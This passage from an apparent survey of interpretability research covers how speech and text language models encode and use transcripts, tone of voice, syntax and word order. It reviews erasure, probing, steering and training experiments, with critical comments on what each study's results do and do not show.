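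| Recordings | Wav2Vec 2.0 before, % | After, % | HuBERT before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 | 19.23 | 21.57 |

Erasing gender information barely affected Wav2Vec 2.0. HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech, although its error rate remained low. Krishnan and colleagues did not erase random directions for comparison, so it is unclear whether HuBERT uses gender information or the erasure damaged something else.

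The result for Wav2Vec 2.0 does not show that all its layers ignore gender either. Each early layer recovered most of the gender information that LEACE had just removed from its input, probably from nonlinear traces, which a small MLP probe could detect. The last two layers could not recover it. In the final four layers of both recognizers, linear probes found gender only in the first and last frames of a recording, which often contain silence. The frames in between, which produce most of the transcript, seem to have lost it by those layers.

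## Speech-language models: the hidden transcript and the tone of voice

A speech recognizer only has to write down what someone said, while a speech-language model also has to respond to it, for example by answering a spoken question or describing the speaker's mood. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three-part design. An audio encoder, often Whisper's, converts the recording into a sequence of vectors. A projector turns these into vectors of the size a text language model takes as input. The language model then processes them together with a written prompt and writes the answer.

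The older alternative is a cascade, in which a recognizer transcribes the recording and a text model receives only the transcript, without the tone of voice or anything else that spelling leaves out. A speech-language model could use this information, and its design does not require it to turn the speech into words first.

### Comparing a speech model with its own cascade

Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, started from tasks in which the transcript contains everything needed for the answer. If *A* is the audio, *T* its transcript and *Y* the correct answer, these are tasks with

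*I*(*A*; *Y* | *T*) ≈ 0,

which means that the audio adds almost no information about the answer once the transcript is known. The hypothesis is that on such tasks a speech model should give the same answers as a cascade with the same language model, including the same wrong ones.

This prediction goes beyond what its premise supports. Two systems with equally good information can still make different mistakes, so disagreement would not show that the speech model works without a transcript. Agreement would not show that it builds one, either.

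Billa built each cascade by pairing Whisper with the language model inside the corresponding speech model, Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox and Qwen2 7B for Qwen2-Audio. If a cascade used a different language model, differences in reasoning could be mistaken for differences in how the systems process sound. Three of the tasks used synthesized speech and required only the words: sorting news into four topics, judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and answering common-sense questions. Two others, recognizing emotion and sarcasm, used recordings from television shows.

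The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*_observed − *p*_chance) / (1 − *p*_chance),

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Ultravox and its cascade reached 0.93 on news topics. If the four topics were equally common, that would mean the same answer about 95% of the time. When both chose a wrong topic, it was the same one in 96% of cases, and 81% of these shared errors occurred despite a correct transcription. Agreement was lower on common-sense questions (0.78) and sentiment (0.75). Matching the language models made a difference, since kappa on the common-sense questions was only 0.65 against a cascade with a different one.

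Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on the same three tasks. On sarcasm, kappa was 0.05, but Qwen2-Audio was only 52.8% accurate on a two-way choice, so there is no sign that the speaker's voice helped it. Both speech models also recognized emotion less accurately than Billa's strongest cascade, which had only the words.

### Reading the transcript from inside

The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and applies the model's output layer to it, as if the computation had ended there. When Billa applied it to the audio positions of Ultravox, recognizable text appeared in the later layers. About a third of the tokens decoded at layer 31 occurred in the real transcript. One recording contained the phrase "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", and the lens produced "the House of Commons in July". The share of decoded tokens that occurred in the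 transcript peaked at 23% in Qwen2-Audio.

Billa then gave Ultravox's rough internal text to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. On news topics, the copy's agreement with Ultravox was 0.94, slightly higher than the Whisper cascade's. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic. On sentiment, agreement fell to 0.14, and the copy was right 51% of the time, compared with 84% for Ultravox. Ultravox must therefore have had more information about the sentence than the lens recovered. Billa treats agreement in this test as evidence that the internal text causes Ultravox's answers. But a different model read the text, so the test shows whether the text contains enough information for a task, not whether Ultravox uses it.

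A hidden transcript can also appear in models that nobody trained to transcribe. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models that receive and produce speech as discrete sound units, some of them trained on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence. In a version of Llama 3.2 3B with a third of its training data in this mixed form, the lens ranked the spoken word among its top ten tokens in at least one layer for 49% of words. The figure was 4% without mixed sequences and 2% without earlier training on text. Models with clearer transcripts also tended to score higher on spoken tests of factual knowledge (rank correlation 0.70), but Sternberg and colleagues point out that these results do not show that the models use the transcript.

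### Erasing the text

To test whether the models use the hidden transcript, Billa applied LEACE, which removes the directions that covary with a set of labels, at nine layers of the language model at once. Text has no single obvious label, so Billa tried three: the first word of the utterance, the character that a probe assigned to each audio frame, and how often each character occurred in the whole utterance. As controls, Billa erased pitch and energy, or 159 random directions. Each table cell gives accuracy in percent, first for Ultravox and then for Qwen2-Audio.

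| Information erased | Dimensions | News topic | Sentiment | Common sense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 | 40.8 / 43.5 | 57.2 / 52.8 |
| First word | 159 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Character in each frame | 49 | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 4.1 |
| Character frequencies | 48 | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 4.1 | 34.5 / 15.5 |
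| Pitch and energy | 2 | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 25.5 | 53.2 / 50.0 |
| Random directions | 159 | 78.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 51.0 | 18.9 / 19.1 | 51.2 / 50.0 |

Billa concludes that both models need an internal text representation. The collapse is too complete to support that conclusion by itself, because a model that had lost all information about the recording could still guess, and would be right about half the time on sentiment. A score of 0% means that the model gave no valid answers. The erasers also ran while the models were writing, and a language model without the directions that distinguish words may be unable to write any. A better test would erase text only at the audio positions and count invalid answers separately.

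The random control also probably removes much less variation than erasing directions that covary with words, since 159 random directions in a space of about 4,096 dimensions contain on average 4% of the variation. Even so, erasing random directions lowered accuracy on common-sense questions by about 12 points in both models and more than halved accuracy on emotion.

The result depended heavily on the choice of labels. Erasing the character in each frame reduced Qwen2-Audio to zero on four tasks but left Ultravox at 63.8% on sentiment. Erasing character frequencies instead did more damage to Ultravox than to Qwen2-Audio on that task. This seems to be because LEACE can only remove what its labels capture. At the first layer tested, the frame-by-frame probe recovered about 50% of the characters from Qwen2-Audio and only 3% from Ultravox. The frame-by-frame labels for Ultravox were therefore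 mostly wrong, and an eraser fitted to them missed much of the text. Had Billa used only this eraser, Ultravox would have seemed to depend far less on text than Qwen2-Audio. Billa attributes the difference between the models to a cross-attention encoder in Qwen2-Audio, but Koduru and colleagues list a plain linear projector for that model, so something else may explain the difference.

Erasing pitch and energy lowered Ultravox's scores by 13 points on news topics and 20 on common-sense questions, although these tasks need only the words. In Qwen2-Audio, Billa found that this eraser had also removed text. The share of characters that the probe could recover fell by up to 0.25 at layer 8. This is plausible because loudness varies with the sounds in a word. In Ultravox, the probe recovered almost as much text as before, and the drop in its scores remains unexplained. Synthetic voices may have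 contributed, because the losses on natural recordings were only 3 to 4 points. Billa also takes Qwen2-Audio's 18-point loss on emotion as a sign that the model makes some use of the voice, but random erasure lowered its score on the same task by 24 points.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, offer more specific evidence about what form the words take in the same two models. They identified the attention heads and MLP neurons that mattered most for answering a question about a statement, once when the statement was written and once when it was spoken. Exchanging the two sets reduced performance almost to chance at the positions of the statement, but made little difference at the positions of the question and the answer. The second result is less surprising because the sets already overlapped heavily there, but it fits the idea that the models convert speech into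 something their later layers can process like text.

The hidden transcript need not be a faithful record of the sound. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the audio of single words with silence and tested six systems, including two general speech-language models. For 33 to 49% of the words that a system had transcribed correctly, silencing the word reduced its probability by no more than half. When the systems transcribed the edited recordings freely, they still wrote most of the words and phrases that had met this threshold. Context must have supplied some of them, though neighbouring sounds may have helped.

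A model that sorts spoken news correctly must use information about the words. The experiments make it likely that Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio use this information in a form close to the one they use for written text, but the experiments do not establish that either model needs a complete transcript.

### Tone of voice

Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained probes to identify the style and asked the models to describe the speaker's tone.

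| | Qwen2-Audio, % | Qwen2.5-Omni, % |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, best encoder layer | 82 | 84 |
| Probe accuracy, end of the language model | 78–80 | 74 |
| Correct descriptions, all styles | 19.7 | 53.7 |
| Correct descriptions, whispering | 1.2 | 93.9 |

Qwen2-Audio did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 14.3% of the time. For "Go to hell!" it described the tone as angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles. Style was easier to read from its last layers than from the other model's, yet Qwen2-Audio used style less. It depends on the words of a recording to answer questions about it but makes little use of the speaking style, although a simple probe can read the style from every layer.

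Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which would favor retaining information about how speech sounds. The two models also have different projectors and come from different generations of Qwen, so this comparison alone cannot show that training caused the difference.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for where models lose tone. A model may fail to encode it, encode the wrong category, or encode the right one but not express it in the answer. They tested four models on questions and statements with the same words, such as "He is on the lilo", and on two collections of emotional speech, CREMA-D and VESUS. In eight of the eleven usable combinations of model and task, they could read the correct category from a late layer with the logit lens, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00.

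To measure how much of this reached the answer, they compared three inputs: the written transcript, the transcript with a note such as "(with anger)", and the recording. The share recovered is

(recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript),

where each term is the proportion of cases the model identified correctly, averaged over the emotions where there were four. For example, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.991 with the note and 0.680 with the recording in an additional test, so the recording recovered 60% of the possible gain.

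| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | Phi-4-Multimodal | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 36% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| Emotion, CREMA-D | 48% | 23% (weakly encoded) | 92% | excluded |
| Emotion, VESUS | 24% (weakly encoded) | 16% (weakly encoded) | 43% | 59% |

Seven of the eight combinations with a clear encoding left a substantial part of the gain unused. In the most extreme case, a linear probe could perfectly separate DeSTA2.5-Audio's internal states for questions and statements, yet the model answered "statement" to every recording. The evidence on intonation is otherwise weaker than the evidence on emotion. It comes from only three pairs of sentences, one of which also differs in a word ("We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?"), and in the other three models a linear probe could extract less than half of the available information.

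### Pushing the answer towards a tone

Peng and Nuchged then edited the vector at the position where the model was about to answer, at the layer where the lens worked best. One edit added a multiple of the difference between two class averages, such as angry minus neutral:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*μ*_angry − *μ*_neutral).

In all 18 combinations of model and two-way contrast, increasing the edit strength α moved the odds towards the intended answer. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni recognized 37% of the angry recordings before the edit and all of them at α = 2. But the edit pushes every recording in the same direction, so at high strengths it also made the model call some neutral recordings angry. It changed the model's general bias towards one answer and did not restore its ability to tell the two tones apart.

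The other edit replaced the whole vector with one from a recording of the same speaker saying the same sentence in a different tone, though in one pair the sentences differed by a word. This also moved the odds in the predicted direction every time. The replacement values came from real recordings, which rules out some of the problems with artificial edits. However, a swap this close to the output tends to reproduce the answer the model would have given for the other recording. The shifts confirm that tone already has some effect on the model's odds, often too little to change the answer, but they do not show that the edit made the model use information it had previously left unused.

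### What the output layer can and cannot read

Peng and Nuchged addressed this problem in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) by dividing up the vector. They asked five models to identify one of four emotions by answering A, B, C or D. The output layer multiplies the final vector by each letter's weights to score that letter. Emotion information in directions at right angles to all four sets of weights cannot change these scores, so the output layer cannot read it.

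Across the five models and two collections of speech, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the vector at the answer position was right 75.2% of the time. Part of this gap arose because the models favoured certain answer letters regardless of the recording. Estimating these preferences from unlabelled recordings and subtracting them raised accuracy in all ten cases, by 1 to 14 points. Fitting the best linear rule to the scores of the four answer letters closed more of the gap in every case, but the probe on the whole vector was still 0.6 to 36.8 points more accurate.

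They then paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same sentence with different emotions, and swapped parts of the vector one to four layers below the top. The readable part was the four directions of the letters' weights, and the unreadable part was the four directions outside these that best predicted emotion. The table gives the results for CREMA-D. Its last three columns show how many percentage points more often the answer changed than after swapping four random directions.

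| Model | Answers correct, % | Best rule on the four scores, % | Probe on the vector, % | Readable part | Unreadable part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70 | 90 | 96 | 33.4 | 2.1 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53 | 73 | 87 | 36.3 | 0.4 | 50.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 91 | 94 | 95 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 88.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40 | 59 | 86 | 19.5 | 0.5 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 28 | 35 | 72 | 6.1 | −0.6 | 26.1 |

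Across both collections, swapping the readable part added 1.8 to 36.3 points, while swapping the unreadable part added at most 2.1. Swapping the unreadable part moved answers specifically towards the other recording's emotion in only one of the ten cases, by 1.1 points. Yet a probe could identify the emotions of new speakers with 48 to 95% accuracy from three directions in the unreadable part. The size of the edit does not explain the difference between the two swaps' effects, since in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D the edit to the unreadable part was more than twice as large.

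The result applies only to the four directions chosen, not to everything outside the readable part. In Audio Flamingo 3, swapping the whole vector changed the answer far more often than swapping either part, so most of what determined the answer was outside both parts. Layers after the edit can still convert information that the output layer cannot read into a form it can read.

At layer 20 of 32 in Qwen2-Audio, swapping the unreadable part moved answers towards the other emotion as often as swapping the readable part did. Closer to the output, the effect of swapping the unreadable part faded, while the effect of swapping the readable part grew. If later layers do not move emotion information into the readable directions in time, a probe may therefore still detect it, but it may have little chance of affecting the answer.

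### When the prompt contradicts the voice

Text in the input can also override what a model encodes about the voice. Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, gave six models recordings along with text that contradicted them, such as a claim that a female speaker was male. The models followed the text 78% of the time on average. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from the middle of the encoder onwards.

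Banerjee and colleagues tried to reduce the text's influence by blocking attention to the false claim. In multiple-choice questions, they stopped the answer position from attending to the claim at any layer. Qwen2-Audio still followed the claim 98% of the time, presumably because information from it had already reached other words. When the model answered freely, they stopped every word it wrote from attending to the claim in layers 10 to 21. This reduced how often it followed the text from 100% to 38%. At least in free answers, Qwen2-Audio could use what it encoded about the speaker's voice once the written claim had less influence.

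## From "the model uses it" to "the model had to learn it"

Every intervention described so far edits a model after its training has ended. Hao and Linzen reversed the subject's number in 25 versions of BERT, but all of them shared one architecture. A different network might predict words just as well while encoding number differently or not at all. To show that a task requires a structure, researchers have to change how or what models learn, or prove that good predictions depend on the structure.

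### Equal accuracy, different rules

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. A network could use either of two rules on the training strings, because every string satisfied both or neither. The counting rule requires as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to follow an opening bracket that it can match. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

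Strings such as "())(" distinguish the two rules because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly. Some networks accepted almost all such strings, and others rejected most of them. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and random seed. Li and colleagues found a similar split among 79 transformers that learned to turn English statements into questions. Some moved the first auxiliary verb to the front, while others moved the main clause's auxiliary, a rule that depends on phrase structure.

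Editing one of the nesting networks could show that it uses nesting, but its training task did not require nesting. Intervention results may also fail to carry over to new inputs. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule, but when Li and colleagues ablated these heads, they found that some kinds worked against the rule. The effect that disabling a head had on ordinary strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on the strings that distinguished between the rules.

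### Suppressing syntactic attention during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) obstructed the development of a syntactic structure in BERT during training. Ordinarily, some attention heads come to specialize in syntactic relations. For instance, one may link verbs to their objects and another nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues tracked this specialization by using the heads' attention to guess the dependency links in each sentence. The guesses suddenly became much more accurate at the start of a steep fall in the model's loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs rose soon afterwards.

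To find out whether the grammatical ability depended on the syntactic attention, they added a term to the training loss:

*L* = *L*_words + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*).

*L*_words is BERT's usual loss for predicting masked words. The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser joined by a dependency link, and γ(*i*, *j*) is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Each model received further training on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

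| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | GLUE, % | BLiMP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74 | 74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the sudden rise in grammatical ability did not occur. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, so the penalized model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing. It may have represented some syntax in another way, since information can travel between two words through a third, as it did in the BERT that Lasri and colleagues tested. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use the words most closely tied to a given word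 by syntax, which are often the most informative words in the sentence, so some of the damage may come from losing access to useful words, whatever their syntactic role.

Rewarding syntactic attention left BLiMP accuracy unchanged and made word prediction much worse. The strength of syntactic attention also did not correlate with the model's abilities across ordinary training runs with different random seeds.

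Briefly suppressing syntactic attention early in training slightly improved word prediction, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which a model learns sooner if it cannot rely on syntax. While the penalty was applied, the loss had a separate early drop at around step 6,000. Lifting the penalty before this drop allowed syntactic attention to develop normally or even faster. Lifting it well after the drop was too late to produce the usual jump, and lifting it during the drop produced the worst models.

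The timing of such experiments matters because models can learn grammar early. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), models learned agreement after about 2,000 steps, within the first 2% of training. An intervention that starts later can test whether a model needs to keep a structure, but not whether it needed the structure to learn agreement.

Researchers can also supply structure in advance. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models on strings of matching brackets before any English. With one of the English datasets, this changed overall BLiMP accuracy from 79.6% to 79.0%, a difference within the variation between runs. Practice with formal structure evidently does not help models learn English grammar, though brackets may be too unlike phrases to help.

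### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues removed structure from the training text instead. They trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia after moving every word in each sentence to a random new position. They then trained them further on benchmark tasks with normal word order.

The table shows accuracy on three tasks. The first is natural language inference. The second, PAWS, is judging whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The third is subject-verb agreement in sentences with an attractor, tested without further training.

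| Pretraining text | Inference, % | PAWS, % | Agreement, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled in four-word chunks | 83.8 | 94.3 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 |

Shuffling the word order of the pretraining text lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average across the benchmarks scored by accuracy, but accuracy on agreement fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Word order in the pretraining text therefore matters much more for agreement than for the benchmarks.

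Either the benchmarks can be solved without word order, or the models learned what they needed about it from the benchmarks' training sentences. Sinha and colleagues shuffled those sentences too and found evidence for both explanations. Accuracy fell only slightly when the task was to judge whether two questions are duplicates, but it fell noticeably on most other tasks, with one of the largest drops on PAWS.

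The probe results were misleading. A nonlinear probe recovered 87.0% of dependency links from the normal model, 79.4% from the shuffled one, and 80.1% from the model trained on randomly drawn words, which had no sentences to learn grammar from.

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, reply that the shuffled text still contained information about order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the tokens of a long word stayed together and in order. In short sentences, neighbouring words often ended up side by side again by chance. Even shuffling individual tokens leaves a faint clue, because short and long sentences tend to contain different words.

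Ravishankar and colleagues gave the models normal sentences and trained a linear classifier to tell which of two words came first. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 72% of the time for the shuffled model, 80% for the normal model and 50% for a model with no information about position. This shows that the shuffled model could keep track of positions, which would help it learn word order during further training, but not that it had already learned English word order.

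Shuffled pretraining did more harm on some other tasks. One requires working out what the pronouns refer to in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". The answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 62.9%, about the accuracy of the model with no information about position. The score fell from 73.5 to 61.1 on a reading-comprehension test, but by only 2 points on a test of choosing likely causes and effects.

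These experiments are better evidence about tasks than about models. If a model scores well on a task after pretraining on shuffled text, then a high score on that task does not require whatever the shuffling removed. A model trained on normal text might still use word order on the same task. Even if that model depends on word order, the task may not require it, because another model might do without it.

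The conclusion also depends on what the shuffling removed. The words of a sentence often limit how they can be arranged, and *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) concludes that an unordered set of words carries almost as much information as the ordered sequence. A model might therefore reconstruct some syntax from shuffled text, although the low agreement scores suggest that Sinha and colleagues' models could not reconstruct it accurately.

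Newer models also hardly need word order for some tasks. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), language models read worked reasoning for competition mathematics problems and gave the final answer. They still extracted most answers when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but almost none when the words were replaced with random ones. Because the study changed the input of models that were already trained, it shows what they need to extract an answer but doesn't test what models need to learn to reason.

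### What word order is worth for prediction

Word order matters much more for predicting text, which language models spend most of their training on, than for benchmarks. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text with altered word order and compared their perplexity with that on normal text. Random shuffling raised perplexity by 84% in GPT-2 and 92% in Llama 3.2 3B. Reversing the text changed perplexity by about 1% or less. Rearranging each sentence by a fixed scheme raised it by 58% in GPT-2, 37% in Llama 3.2 3B and 17% in Qwen2.5 14B.

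A perfect predictor would do equally well on any rearrangement that can be undone, because no information is lost. For example, the probability of a sentence is the same whether you multiply each word's probability given the words before it or given the words after it. Random shuffling, however, destroys information. How much worse a network does on a fixed rearrangement therefore measures how hard that rearrangement is for it to learn. The larger models learned such rules more easily, though size may not be the only reason, since they had already learned from large amounts of normal text.

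*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) trained GPT-2 models on nine languages and on altered versions unlike any human language, and concluded that the models fail to distinguish possible languages from impossible ones. Training a model to predict text thus rewards it for learning the text's regularities, whether or not they are the kind found in human grammar.

### Parsing as the best way to predict

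Artificial languages allow a stronger argument, because the experimenter knows which rules produced the text. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. They proved that a classic parsing method, the inside-outside algorithm, achieves the lowest possible loss for predicting masked words in such text.

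The algorithm computes two quantities for every category *A*, such as noun phrase, and every stretch of words from position *i* to position *j*. The inside probability α is the probability that *A* expands into exactly those words. It adds up every way to divide the stretch into two smaller phrases:

α(*A*, *i*, *j*) = Σ_{B,C} Σ_k P(*A* → *B C*) α(*B*, *i*, *k*) α(*C*, *k*+1, *j*).

The outside probability β(*A*, *i*, *j*) is the probability that the grammar produces all the other words, with an *A* filling the gap. If the word at position *i* is masked, the best possible prediction is

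P(*w* | other words) = Σ_A β(*A*, *i*, *i*) P(*A* → *w*) / Σ_A β(*A*, *i*, *i*).

Take the ambiguous sentence "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". Suppose that, over all its parses, the verb in the gap is plural with a probability of 75% and singular with a probability of 25%. If, under the grammar, 40% of plural verbs are "were" and 40% of singular verbs are "was", the best prediction is 30% for "were" and 10% for "was".

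The theorem shows that parsing is enough for optimal prediction, but not that it is necessary. If two contexts call for different predictions, a perfect predictor's internal states must differ by the time it makes those predictions. After "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinet", for example, the predictor must have kept something that distinguishes the subjects, but it does not have to build a tree or store grammatical number along a single direction.

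### Where approximate prediction escapes the argument

Real models are not perfect predictors, and most could not run the full algorithm as Zhao and colleagues implemented it. For an English grammar with about 1,600 categories and sentences of 25 words, their version would need 1,600 attention heads per layer and vectors with 80,000 dimensions. BERT Base has 12 heads per layer and 768 dimensions. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested smaller versions that use only the most frequent phrase categories. They scored parsing with F1, which measures how well the predicted phrases match the correct ones.

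| Phrase categories used | Parsing score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.8 | 50.8 |
| 40 | 75.4 | 54.1 |
| 20 | 71.9 | 55.2 |
| 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

With 10 categories, the algorithm loses 18 points of parsing accuracy while perplexity rises by 17%. Perplexity and parsing accuracy are even less closely linked in trained networks. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on text generated from the grammar, which meant that a probe had no meaning in the text to exploit. A one-layer network had a perplexity only about 4% higher than a 12-layer one (110.6 against 106.7). But a linear probe recovered phrase structure with a score of 63.2 from the smaller network and 71.3 from the larger one, compared with 81.6 for the exact algorithm. These probe results also don't show whether either network used the structure.

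*Language Models as Models of Language* raises the possibility that models first memorize particular constructions, and that training then forces them to learn syntax to improve their predictions. The strength of that pressure depends on how much ignoring syntax increases a model's loss. If a syntactic distinction matters for a share *q* of words, and ignoring it raises the loss on each of those words by *d* nats, the average loss rises by *q* × *d*.

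Suppose that one word in 1,000 is a verb separated from its subject by an attractor, and that a model gives the verb's singular and plural forms equal probability. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss on each such verb. Averaged over all words, the loss rises by 0.0007 nats and perplexity by 0.07%. A model whose loss is within 0.0007 nats of the best possible cannot be guessing on every such verb, but a model further away could be. Nobody knows the best possible loss for natural text, so a low overall loss doesn't show whether a model is guessing on these verbs.

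The argument works better for a test in which every answer depends on the distinction, such as one made only of attractor sentences, provided the test rules out shortcuts like matching the verb to the first noun.

A speech recognizer that transcribes both "cat" and "cap" correctly must distinguish their final sounds, but it may not need to represent *t* as one category shared by all the words that contain it. A training experiment could test this by penalizing a recognizer whenever a probe can identify phonemes in its states, then measuring how many words it gets wrong. Chen et al., Sinha et al. and Zhao et al. experimented only with text, so their results do not show whether speech recognition requires phonemes.

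### Tracing an encoding back to the training data

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, tested whether a model had learned to encode hidden variables because they were behind its training text. The text described a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the starting grid, the final grid and a program of 6 to 10 actions, such as "move" and "turn right", that led from one to the other. The model never received the grids in between, but knowing them would help it predict the program. For instance, if the robot is one space short of its goal before the last action, that action is probably "move".

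Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's position and direction, and whether it faced a rock, after each action. A probe might work these out from the actions by itself, so they also trained probes for an imaginary robot that followed altered rules, such as turning left after "turn right". They then subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

effect = accuracy for the real rules − accuracy for the altered rules.

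The altered rules are just as easy to compute, so a probe with no help from the model should do equally well on both. If the probe does better on the real rules, the model contributed something it had learned from text those rules produced. Jin and Rinard prove this for any pair of rule sets that meets certain conditions, so there is no need to train a second language model on the altered rules.

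The differences were positive for all their probes but much smaller than the raw accuracies. For states after 6 to 10 actions, which also occurred as final grids in training, a probe with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate and the difference was about 15 points. For states after fewer than 6 or more than 10 actions, the probe was more accurate, at about 58%, but the model contributed less, with a difference of only about 7 points.

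This connects what the model encodes to the process that produced its training text, which an ordinary probe cannot do. Jin and Rinard did not edit the model's states, so their result does not show that the model uses the encoding. Nor does it show that another model would need it. The method is also hard to apply to categories such as parts of speech because, as they point out, it is unclear what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. Agreement would be easier to study, since an experimenter could produce text in which verbs agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject.

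### Controlling how often a structure occurs

A model can also fail to learn a structure that the best predictions require. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, trained LSTMs and transformers on strings from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states and emit a symbol at each step. The best prediction is therefore known at every point. One automaton produced some strings that had to contain an odd number of *b*s. To predict whether such a string could end, a network had to track whether the number of *b*s so far was odd or even.

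With more examples, the transformers' error in the state for an odd count levelled off, while the LSTMs' error fell to about a tenth of that level. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested only one size of each network and do not present this as a thorough comparison. Still, given the same task and data, the LSTMs learned the required structure much better than the transformers.

They mainly wanted to know how the frequency of a structure in the training data affects learning. Simply comparing datasets can give the wrong answer, because datasets in which a symbol is rare may differ in other ways too. They therefore developed an algorithm that produces datasets in which the symbol occurs an exact number of times. It replaces each probability in the automaton with a list of the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 or more occurrences. For example, if two steps each have a 30% chance of producing the symbol,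 the combined list is 49% for none, 42% for one and 9% for two. The algorithm can then sample only from the strings that give the desired total.

In an ordinary comparison across 952 randomly generated automata, a symbol seemed harder to learn the more often it occurred, up to about 250 occurrences. When the experimenters set the number of occurrences themselves, more examples made the symbol easier to learn. The automata that naturally produced few examples had been easier to learn for other reasons. The same problem could affect studies of natural language. Boguraev and colleagues, for instance, linked the frequency of English filler-gap constructions to how well interventions transferred between them, but did not vary how often the constructions occurred in training.
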